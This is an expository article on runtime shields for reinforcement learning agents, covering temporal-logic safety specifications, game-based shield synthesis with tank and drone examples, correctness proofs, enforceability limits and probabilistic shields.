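# Runtime shields and symbolic enforcement layers over learned policies

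## What a shield is and where the idea comes from

A shield is a component that sits between a decision-making system and its environment and stops any action that could break a stated safety rule. For a system that learns, engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule, written in formal logic, and a model of how the environment responds to actions. Shields belong to runtime enforcement, the study of how to keep a running system within its specification. The first shields guarded digital circuits. Since 2017, researchers have also used them with controllers that learn from experience, whose behavior nobody knows in advance.

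### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, uses the example of a delivery drone that earns reward for reaching its target and loses a little for every step it takes. The drone's policy is the rule by which it picks its next move. "Fly east unless a building is in the way" would be a policy, though policies today are usually neural networks.

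The standard model of the drone's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from each state to each next state. In the review's example, the drone crosses a grid of cells in a southwest wind. If it steers north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into 5B, where there is a building. A trace records the states and actions of a run in order, such as "4A, north, 5B". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

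At the start, the agent has no information about which moves do harm. Many successful methods are model-free, meaning the agent builds no model of its surroundings and learns only by trial and error. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes safety as especially hard for these methods, because the agent has to try a lot of unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe. This is harmless in a video game but dangerous when the agent is flying a drone over a city.

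The obvious remedy, subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the drone hits something, makes harmful actions rarer but doesn't rule them out. An agent that maximises expected reward will still take a risk if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a shortcut between two buildings gains the drone 2 points per trip but ends in a crash once in a hundred flights. With a crash penalty of 100, the drone loses an average of 1 point per trip to crashes, so the shortcut is still the better route. A penalty of 1,000 raises the average loss to 10 points and makes the shortcut the worse route. But the drone learns about the penalty only by crashing, and a neural network trained on a limited number of flights may still occasionally steer into the gap. Even after training, an agent that has stopped exploring and acts on its best knowledge may still choose an unsafe action, as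 Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 review.

### Three families of safe reinforcement learning

The same review divides the field into reward shaping, constrained optimisation and shielding. Penalties are the simplest kind of reward shaping. A more refined kind derives the reward automatically from a logical formula for the desired behaviour, so that an agent which maximises its reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This improves on guessing the size of penalties, but it concerns only the finished policy, and the agent can still do damage during training.

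Constrained optimisation removes safety from the reward and tracks it with a separate signal, called a cost. The agent maximises reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. For example, a drone operator might tolerate an average of one near miss per thousand flights. The designer does not have to decide how many deliveries are worth one crash. However, the limit applies to an average, and the agent must still estimate costs from experience. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues notes that the method does not guarantee safety during learning.

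Shielding leaves the reward alone and blocks unsafe actions from the first training step onwards. It requires somebody to supply a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment before learning begins, which is the work that model-free learning was meant to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the founding paper of the approach, concedes that this is its main downside but argues that it is unavoidable, because if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, a shield needs some model to determine which actions to permit. The argument seems right for a guarantee that has to hold from the first step. It is weaker where a few early accidents are acceptable, and the other two families remain appealing in those cases. The families can also be combined. A shield can add penalties for risky actions to the reward, and some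 researchers working on constrained optimisation have used a small model of only the safety aspects to restrict what the agent may try.

### Stating the rule

A shield can enforce a rule only if a machine can check it. Most of the rules that shields enforce are safety specifications, which state that something bad never happens, such as "The water in the tank never falls below one litre." They can also cover a stretch of time, as in "Whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds." Both are safety specifications because any trace that violates them does so within finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair the violation.

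Liveness properties state that something good eventually happens, for instance that the drone reaches its destination. A drone that has wandered for ten hours has not yet violated this property, since it may still arrive. Enforcing a safety rule means avoiding certain steps, but no single step violates a liveness rule, and a shield may intervene too early, when the agent would soon have reached the goal by itself. Adding a deadline solves this problem, because "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety specification. Without a deadline, a shield can at least keep the goal reachable, for example by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way.

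Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) has an example that illustrates them well, a crossing of a highway and a farm road.

| Operator | Meaning | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| X | next | X farm_green: the farm road has a green light at the next step |
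| G | always | G not (highway_green and farm_green): the two roads never have green together |
| F | eventually | F farm_green: the farm road gets a green light at some point |
| U | until | farm_red U highway_red: the farm road stays red until the highway turns red |

The formula with F is a liveness property. The formula with U is partly one too, because the standard definition of U also requires the highway light to turn red at some point. Nesting the operators gives longer rules. For instance, G(highway_green → X not farm_green) forbids the lights from changing from green on the highway to green on the farm road in a single step.

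Software can translate a safety specification of this kind into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks the run and enters an error state as soon as the system violates the specification. Bloem and colleagues impose three rules on the crossing: never green for both roads, red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and no change of green from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. Besides the error state, the automaton needs only three states: highway green, farm road green, and both red. From "highway green" it may stay where it is or move to "both red". It enters the error state if the farm road turns green at that point, or if an emergency vehicle approaches and the highway stays green. The controller that runs the lights may also use traffic sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather. The automaton includes none of these, so it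 can stay small even when the controller is too complex to verify.

### The shield in the loop

An automaton by itself registers a violation only when it happens. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading towards a cliff has to brake long before the edge, while everything still looks normal. To rule out states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, the shield needs a simplified model of how the environment can develop, called the abstraction. The abstraction may be coarse, but it must allow every behaviour that the real environment can show.

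In their example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, between 0 and 1 litre per second flow out, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for three seconds. The resulting shield blocks the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. How much energy the heater uses at each water level is unknown, and the shield doesn't depend on it. The learning agent learns this while acting within the shield's limits.

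There are two places in the loop where a shield can go. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses. At every time step it reads those features of the state that the rules mention, works out which actions are safe, and passes the list to the agent. The agent picks one, the environment carries it out, and the agent learns from the reward as usual. A post-shield acts after the choice. The agent selects any action it likes; the shield forwards a safe one unchanged and puts a safe one in the place of an unsafe one. (The 2017 paper has "preemptive" and "post-posed" for the two; the shorter names came later.)

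A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learner. Common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but a pre-shield is hard to add to an algorithm that has no such version. A post-shield can be added to almost any policy, including one that has finished training and that its operators treat as a black box. However, it complicates learning. If the drone chooses to fly north and the shield sends it east, it is unclear which action should get the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat the rejected action. One is to punish it, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not ensure that the final policy is free of it. The other is to give it the reward received for the substitute action, but then the agent may learn a policy full of unsafe choices because they never have bad consequences.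 In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. A post-shield may also slow exploration. To reduce this effect, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

A useful shield must be permissive as well as safe. Permissiveness, also called minimal interference, means that the shield forbids an action only where it could endanger safety, and otherwise leaves the agent as free as if there were no shield. Safety alone would be easy to achieve by keeping the lights at the crossing red forever, which satisfies all three rules, or by never letting a drone take off, which prevents it from hitting buildings.

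### Where the idea comes from

The general pattern existed in control theory by the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), modeled the controlled process as a generator of event sequences and looked for the largest set of legal sequences that a supervisor can enforce. The supervisor can disable certain events but cannot force any to happen, much as a pre-shield removes some actions and lets the agent choose from the rest.

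Computer security developed a similar idea separately. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. One of his automata uses two states to bar a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, pairs a complex controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers trust. As Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the others through.

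Bloem and colleagues introduced the term "shield" and a way to construct shields automatically in 2015. They wanted to guard hardware designs, where Schneider's remedy of halting the system doesn't work because a circuit cannot stop mid-operation. Their shield instead corrects a wrong output immediately, changing as little as possible. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a paper published at AAAI in 2018. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method for continuous systems that uses a theorem prover for verification.

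When shields moved from circuits to learning agents, their guarantees came to depend on a model of the agent's surroundings. The rules at the crossing hold whatever the traffic does, because they concern only the lights, which the shield sets, and the emergency signal, which it reads. A rule such as "the drone never hits a building" also involves wind, walls and other aircraft, so a shield can enforce it only as far as its model describes them correctly. Könighofer and colleagues make this point in their 2025 review, where they write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and no shield can ensure that a camera system has recognised an obstacle. In a grid world, the model can be exact because the experimenter wrote the rules. For a real aircraft it is an estimate, and for a language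 model with general access to a computer, it is not obvious what the shield's model would need to contain.

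## What is proved when the environment model is exact

An agent behind a shield never breaks its safety specification, however little it has learned, as long as the environment model allows everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues derive this guarantee from how they construct the shield. They write one automaton for the specification and one for the environment, combine the two into a game, and compute the positions from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in those positions.

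### From two automata to a game

In the example of the hot-water tank, the rule limits both the water level and the switching of the valve. In linear temporal logic, the three-second requirement for opening the valve reads

G((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open)).

If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that. A matching formula applies the same rule to closing. The specification automaton therefore has to track the valve's current setting and whether the valve has kept it for one second, for two, or for at least three, which makes six combinations. It also needs to track whether the water level is below 1, above 99 or in between, but not the exact level.

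The abstraction is also an automaton, and it reads the same sequence of labels and actions. (A label is the part of a state that the shield can see, in this case the water level.) The automaton enters its error state when the water does something that the model rules out. At the tank's flow rates, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is closed, so a jump from 50 to 53 litres within a second leads to the error state. An automaton is an abstraction of an MDP only if no trace of that MDP leads to the automaton's error state.

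Alshiekh and colleagues then run both automata side by side. A position in the game is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the specification automaton and m is a state of the abstraction automaton. In each round, the environment picks a label l, the agent answers with an action a, and both automata read the pair (l, a). The next position is

δ((q, m), l, a) = (δ_spec(q, (l, a)), δ_env(m, (l, a))).

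The agent loses if the play reaches a position where the specification automaton is in its error state and the abstraction automaton is not, and wins otherwise. To keep the game small, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all losing positions into one error position, and all positions where the abstraction has failed into one "paradise" position, from which the agent always wins. The tank's game then has 602 positions, a number that depends only on the rule and the abstraction.

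Treating the environment as an opponent is pessimistic because it ignores how likely each event is. In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues apply this approach to the delivery drone by removing the probabilities from the MDP and letting an adversary choose the wind direction. If the drone flies north or east from cell 4A, the adversary can push it into the building at 5B, so 4A counts as lost even if such gusts are rare. But the guarantee does not depend on probability estimates. If the adversary can win from every state, the designer has to accept some risk and use a different kind of shield.

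### Working backwards to the winning region

To find the positions from which the agent can no longer avoid a loss, the algorithm starts from the losing positions and works backwards. Let D₀ be the set of losing positions. Each pass adds the positions from which the environment can force the play into the set collected so far:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {g : for some label l, every action a gives δ(g, l, a) ∈ Dᵢ}.

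Since the game has finitely many positions, some pass eventually adds nothing new, and the algorithm stops at this fixpoint. The positions in the set are the dangerous ones, and all others form the winning region W. The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph, according to the 2025 review.

For the tank, one can follow the passes by hand, starting from an overflow at 100 litres. An open valve can add 2 litres a second, so the agent has already lost at 98 litres if the valve must stay open for one more second, and at 96 if it must stay open for two more. At 94 with a closed valve that is free to switch, the agent has not lost, because it can leave the valve closed. But opening the valve commits it to three seconds of inflow, which can bring the level to 100, so opening is an unsafe action in a safe position. At 93, opening the valve can bring the level only to 99, and the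 agent can then close the valve, after which the level cannot rise.

At the lower end, the tank may lose 1 litre per second while the valve is closed. If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres, it must keep it closed for three seconds, and the level could fall to 0. If it closes the valve at 4 litres, at least 1 litre remains when it can open the valve again. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because the inflow is at least as large as the outflow.

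This explains the two limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report for their shield, which does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres or close when it is below 4. The same arithmetic covers the other cases in which the valve has kept its setting for three seconds and may switch.

| Level in litres | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it must open | it must stay open |
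| 2 to 3 | free choice | it must stay open |
| 4 to 93 | free choice | free choice |
| 94 to 97 | it must stay closed | free choice |
| 98 to 99 | it must stay closed | it must close |

The shield follows directly from W. In position g with label l, a pre-shield gives the agent the set {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W} to choose from. A post-shield forwards the agent's action a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W. Otherwise it executes a substitute a′ that leads into W, which the designer may choose freely but must fix in advance. The planning is finished before the agent's first step, so at runtime the shield only tracks its position and looks up the allowed actions or the substitute.

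### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this construction is correct. This means that the specification automaton never enters its error state on any trace that the environment, shield and learner can produce together, and that the shield always leaves the learner at least one action.

The proof is by induction. The play starts in the winning region. From any winning position, whatever label comes next, at least one action leads to another winning position, because otherwise the algorithm would have added the position to the dangerous set. The shield allows only such actions, so the play stays in the winning region and the shield always has an action to allow. Within the winning region, the specification automaton can be in its error state only if the abstraction automaton has failed first, and by assumption the real environment never makes it fail. The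 proof assumes nothing about the learned policy, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained, or deliberately trained to make the tank overflow.

Minimal interference is harder to define, since a blocked action might have turned out well. For example, the tank may not overflow if the agent opens the valve at 94 litres while somebody is running a bath. Alshiekh and colleagues show that every block was necessary given the information in the abstraction. For any trace after which the shield blocks an action, they construct a second MDP in which every outcome the abstraction allows is equally likely at each step. This MDP fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, so the shield cannot distinguish it from the real one. The shield blocks an action only if the environment player could then force a violation, and a violation of a safety specification takes finitely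 many steps. In the second MDP, those steps occur with positive probability, whatever the learner does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in an environment it is supposed to cover.

Interference is therefore minimal relative to the abstraction, and a coarse abstraction can still block safe actions. Suppose the valve never lets in more than 1.5 litres per second. Opening at 95 litres would then be safe, since 95 + 4.5 = 99.5, but a shield computed with a maximum of 2 litres per second would still block it. Underestimating the inflow is worse, because it voids the safety guarantee. An engineer who is unsure about the inflow can use a higher maximum, which makes the shield safer but more restrictive. Using 3 litres per second instead of 2 lowers the limit for opening from 93 litres to 90.

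### Learning behind a shield

To show that a shielded agent can still learn its task, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the shield and the environment into a new MDP, whose states pair an environment state with a shield state. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from this MDP, while a post-shield gives each unsafe action the consequences of the action that replaces it. Because the result is still an MDP, every algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here.

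The convergence argument requires that the shield's corrections stay fixed over time. A post-shield may pick substitutes at random, but the probabilities must not change. If it replaces one of the drone's moves with "east" in the first week of training and with "west" in the second, the same choice in the same state has different consequences, and no single MDP describes both weeks. Some shields that tolerate risk adjust their threshold during training, an option the 2025 review mentions. The argument does not cover these shields while the threshold is changing.

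The learner must also see the shield's state. At 50 litres, a closed valve opens on command only if it has been closed for three seconds. A learner that sees only the water level would find that the same command at the same level sometimes opens the valve and sometimes doesn't. The learner doesn't need this extra input if the rules only forbid certain states and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction.

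Convergence alone does not show how good the final policy is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap for safety filters, which are closely related to shields but work directly on the original, often continuous, state space instead of a finite abstraction. The paper starts from the largest set of states within which the system can stay safe forever, the counterpart of the winning region. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in this set. A filter φ is perfect if, for every state s in the set and every action a, φ(s, a) is safe, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

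Their theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time, that the environment's dynamics and rewards don't change either, that rewards are bounded, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. Three results follow:

- The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge behind the filter.
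- A policy that is within ε of the best possible return behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that it runs through the same filter.

The third result holds because every policy behind the filter acts like some safe policy, and every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the best achievable return is the same in both settings. The result concerns the end of learning, not how long learning takes. It also requires a perfect filter. A shield computed from a cautious abstraction is imperfect and may block the best safe policy. If the cheapest way to run the tank involves opening the valve at 95 litres, a learner restricted by the 93-litre limit will never find it.

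The condition "through the same filter" also explains why the shield must stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two schemes for assigning reward when the shield replaces an action. In one, the agent's choice earns the reward of the substitute. At 95 litres, "open" and "stay closed" then have the same consequences and the same reward, so the agent cannot learn to prefer "stay closed". If it chooses "open" without the shield, the level could reach 101 litres within three seconds. The other scheme penalises the rejected action, so the agent can learn to avoid it, but only where it has tried that action. With a pre-shield, the agent never tries the blocked actions and so has no experience of what they do. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues accordingly limits the guarantee to the time when the shield is in use.

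### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof of correctness rests on five assumptions:

1. Every action passes through the shield before it takes effect. Schneider requires the same of security monitors, and adds that the monitored program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The shield must also be fast enough, because it cannot halt the environment while it computes.
2. The labels are true. The shield receives a description of the world, and the proof is about that description. In Schneider's example of a program that may not send messages after reading a file, the label "send" has to cover every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".
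3. The abstraction covers everything that the real environment can do.
4. The rule is a safety specification.
5. A safe action exists, at the start and at every later step.

Software can check the fourth and fifth of these before the agent starts. Known procedures can decide whether a formula in linear temporal logic is a safety specification, and if the agent has no way to stay safe, the starting position falls outside the winning region. For example, if a smaller tank holds 7 litres, opening the valve at 1 litre may raise the level to 7 and cause an overflow, and opening it at a higher level is worse. Leaving the valve closed lets the tank run dry. An open valve has to close at some point, and the agent then faces the same choice, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. With a capacity of 8 litres, a shield exists because the agent can open the valve at exactly 1 litre and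 reach at most 7. When no shield exists, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements if possible.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this requirement realizability and defines it for environments where an adversary may choose the transition probabilities. After any behaviour that has complied with the shield so far, there must be a way to keep complying whatever the adversary does. The paper treats soundness as a separate property to prove, because designers compute the shield on a finite abstraction but deploy it on the full system.

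No such check exists for sensors, pipes and valves. The construction assumes that the gauge reads correctly and that the inflow stays below 2 litres per second, but whether these assumptions hold is an empirical question.

If the environment does something the model rules out, such as adding 50 litres in a second, the game moves to the paradise position, which counts as a win for the agent even if the tank has overflowed. Alshiekh and colleagues need this convention because otherwise the environment player could win by making such a move, and the winning region would be empty. Because of the convention, the correctness theorem does not cover a run that has left the model.

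Suppose a worn valve lets in 2.5 litres per second, and the shield permits opening it at 93 litres. A second later the level is 95.5 litres, which is more than the model allows, so the play moves to the paradise position. Every action from there counts as winning, so the shield, if built exactly as described, no longer blocks anything. It could not have prevented a violation by then anyway, because two more seconds of inflow bring the level to 100.5 litres, and closing the valve early breaks the three-second rule.

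An engineer can use the paradise position as an alarm, because reaching it proves that the abstraction is wrong. The 2025 review recommends a preset fallback, such as braking or landing, for a system that has left the winning region. The same remedy seems sensible here and may well help, but the theorem does not cover it. The alarm also works only if the error shows in the labels. A water gauge stuck at 50 litres never triggers it, even while the tank overflows, because the abstraction allows a constant level whether the valve is open or closed. With the valve open, inflow and outflow may both be 1 litre per second, and with the valve closed there may be no outflow.

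### Which rules a runtime enforcer can impose

The restriction to safety specifications has a more basic cause than the shield construction. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only observe a program's steps and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes a single run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates by itself. The monitor cannot rely on future steps, so it must halt a run that is unacceptable as it stands, even if the next step would make it acceptable, because the program might end there. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

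Basin et al. (2012) point out that this class includes access control that depends on a user's earlier actions. A guarantee that a paying customer receives the service falls outside it, because a monitor can block any other action the seller attempts after payment but cannot force the seller to act.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a violation is complete once the time has passed. But halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the monitor cannot prevent the violation. If the rule counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it.

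The tank example shows that a shield, unlike a security monitor, can enforce a rule when stopping is unsafe. Schneider's monitor relies on stopping being always possible and always safe. This assumption is reasonable for many programs but false for the tank, because a controller that halts with the valve open causes an overflow. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues makes a related distinction between enforcers that step in only when the trace is about to violate the rule and enforcers that use a game to plan ahead. Planning ahead requires a model of what the environment can do, so an enforcer needs the abstraction to enforce rules about things it cannot halt.

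Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. In their paper, a monitor must be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning runs that already obey the rule keep their meaning.

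The rule that a program must eventually write an audit entry if it takes any action is not a safety property, because a run with no entry yet can still get one. The monitor can enforce this rule by holding back all actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect. When the program writes the audit entry, the monitor releases everything. If the program never writes one, no actions take effect outside the monitor, and a run without actions satisfies the rule.

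Ligatti and colleagues show that this technique works for every reasonable rule of a type they call infinite renewal. A rule is reasonable if a program can decide whether a finite run obeys it, and if doing nothing obeys it. Under an infinite renewal rule, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties, and rules about transactions that must be complete before they count. It does not include the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the previous one obeys this rule, but some resource is always open after the first step, so the monitor would wait forever.

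The technique also requires actions that the monitor can hold back. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, the monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to react to the reply, and then suppress the email. Actions whose effect depends on timing raise the same problem. The technique therefore does not work for most of a physical controller's actions, because a steering command that arrives two seconds late has a different effect. A shield for a drone or a car can rarely postpone actions, though it can replace them.

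For liveness rules in such systems, the shield has to steer the agent towards the goal, but there is usually no most permissive shield. If a robot must eventually visit a charging station, a shield may let it wander for 10 steps first, or 11, or 1,000. A shield that permits everything any of these permit would let the robot wander for ever. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that avoids this problem. It covers all ω-regular rules, a class that includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic. It uses local conditions on the graph of states instead of a fixed list of safe actions. For example, a robot that keeps returning to a certain junction must at some point take the road towards the charger. The shield raises the probability of the required moves by an amount that depends on an adjustable parameter. With a low setting, the expected reward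 can come as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, provided that the robot can get from every part of the winning region to every other.

This shield needs a model that specifies which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The model must meet stricter requirements than one for a safety shield, which can use an abstraction containing transitions that the real environment lacks, since they only make the shield more cautious. A liveness shield using such an abstraction could rely on a route to the charger that does not exist. Anand and colleagues name abstractions that are accurate in both directions as a challenge for future work.

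Rules about information flow pose a different problem for a monitor, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done in a run that did not take place. Suppose a program reads a secret that is either 0 or 1 and then sends the message "Meet at noon." The message reveals the secret if the program would have sent "Meet at one" for the other value, and reveals nothing if it would have sent the same message. The monitor observes the same run in both cases, so its observations cannot determine whether there is a leak. Schneider concludes that no mechanism that works by monitoring execution can exactly enforce the absence of information flow.

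Blocking can even create a leak. Removing runs from a program never breaks a safety property, because each remaining run still satisfies it by itself. An information-flow property depends on how runs relate to each other, so removing some runs may make the secret and the visible output correlated in those that remain.

In practice, monitors enforce a stricter safety rule that implies no leak occurs, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file. This ban protects the secret if the labels cover every way of reading and sending, but it also blocks every harmless message the program might send after the read.

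## What is proved when some risk must be accepted

If a small probability of violation is acceptable, a shield can enforce a limit on that probability. With a limit of zero, one shield can keep every policy safe without changing any policy that is already safe. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can do both.

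### Why designers accept some risk

In some environments the agent cannot avoid all risk. A 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues gives the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but whose failure can be catastrophic. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic. In a model where an adversary decides when they fail, they may fail at the worst moment every time, and the winning region may be empty. A drone also cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically.

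In other environments, zero risk is possible but restricts the agent too much. In the review's drone example, a zero-risk shield has to treat even some cells three steps away from a building as unsafe. One of Heck and colleagues' test environments is a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, where a zero-risk shield allows only 2% of the choices of an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety.

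The alternative is a specification such as "The probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 0.1." Over unlimited time, this can be almost as strict as zero risk. If every step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, the probability of at least one violation within n steps is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This is 63% after 10,000 steps, more than 99% after 50,000, and eventually above any limit below 1. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often limit the risk only over the next h steps, where h may be the mission length, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure needs. A limit without a horizon still makes sense if the risk ends by itself, for example because the drone lands.

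### Judging each step by itself

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the probabilistic shield that later papers use as their baseline. It requires an MDP with known probabilities. For each action a in the current state, a model checker computes val(a), the lowest possible probability of ever reaching a bad state after a, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. Let optval be the smallest of these values in the current state. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

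δ · val(a) ≤ optval.

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. Under their rule the safest action always remains available, so the lowest achievable risk in each state is the same with and without the shield. The shield looks up stored values, so an operator can change δ while the system is running.

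Jansen and colleagues estimate the probabilities in the MDP from observations. In one example, where a service robot shares a factory floor with transporters, they would observe the transporters in small training environments and count how often each one moves in each direction, given the robot's approximate position. The model checker computes exact risks for the resulting model, but the model is only as accurate as these counts.

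The relative rule does not limit the total risk, and Heck and colleagues show that it can allow an action that exceeds the limit in a single step. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.14, the shield allows the second action because 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07, which is less than the safest action's risk. The rule can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, optval is 0, and the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.01 even though that is well within the limit.

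The 2025 review uses an absolute threshold instead. An action counts as safe if, after it, the agent can still keep the probability of reaching a bad state within h steps at or below ε. This prevents the failure in a single step, but small risks can still add up over several steps. The review shows this with a chain of five states, S0 to S4. In each of the first four states, the agent chooses between action A, which always leads to the next state, and action B, which leads there with probability 0.9 and to a bad state with probability 0.1. The limit is 0.1 over four steps, so the agent may take B once.

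In S0, the shield allows B because the agent can take A from then on and keep the total risk at 0.1. The calculation gives the same result in S1 because it uses only the current state, not what the agent did in S0. The shield therefore allows B in all four states. An agent that takes B every time stays safe with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so its total risk is about 0.34, more than three times the limit.

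In their review, Könighofer and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid this. The shield could allow B in S1 only if the agent did not take it in S0. Such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing bad happened. The shield could also forbid B altogether, which works on the chain but in other environments would block every action in some states even though safe policies exist. They prefer the state-by-state rule and acknowledge its downside. The rule ensures that the agent can always keep the remaining risk within the limit. This is useful for a drone halfway through its flight, but it is weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole flight.

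### Why no shield is both safe and harmless

To find out whether a better rule exists, Heck and colleagues define shields very generally. At each step, a shield receives the whole history of the run and the policy's next choice, and it returns either that choice or a different one. The history includes the probabilities with which the policy picked its earlier actions, which is more information than most shields have. Two properties would be desirable for a limit ν:

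- Strong safety: behind the shield, every policy has a total risk of at most ν.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield never changes a policy whose total risk is already at most ν.

For ν = 0, the classical shield has both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no cycles on which no shield has both.

Suppose the limit is 0.5. From the start state, the agent moves to a left or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In either state it can choose a careful action, which leads to a good end, or a reckless action, which always leads to a bad end. Policies that don't randomise can differ only in these two choices.

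| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield has both properties, and consider the policy that is reckless on both sides. The policy's total risk is 1, so the shield must change at least one of the policy's two choices.

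Suppose the shield changes the choice on the left. At that point, it has observed that the agent went left and chose the reckless action. It would observe the same thing if the policy were reckless on the left and careful on the right, so it must change that policy's choice too. But that policy has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive. If the shield instead keeps the choice on the left, it must change the choice on the right. It then also changes the choice of the policy that is careful on the left and reckless on the right. That policy is also within the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive in this case either.

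Only the start has to change for the same argument to apply to other limits. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, the start can send the agent left or right with probability 0.05 each, directly to the bad end with probability 0.05, and directly to the good end otherwise. One reckless choice then brings the total risk to 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

The theorem holds because the total risk depends on what the policy would do on every possible path, and a shield observes only the path the agent is on. Better models or more computing power don't help, because the theorem applies even to a shield that has the exact probabilities. A monitor meant to prevent information leaks has the same problem, since a leak also depends on runs that did not happen. When the risk limit is zero, every path must be safe by itself, so the shield can check each one without information about the others.

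The theorem assumes that the shield must work for any policy and cannot look inside it. If a policy has finished training and the environment is small enough, an engineer can compute the policy's total risk before deployment and may not need a shield. The engineer cannot do this while the policy is still learning, because its choices in later states may change before the agent reaches them.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

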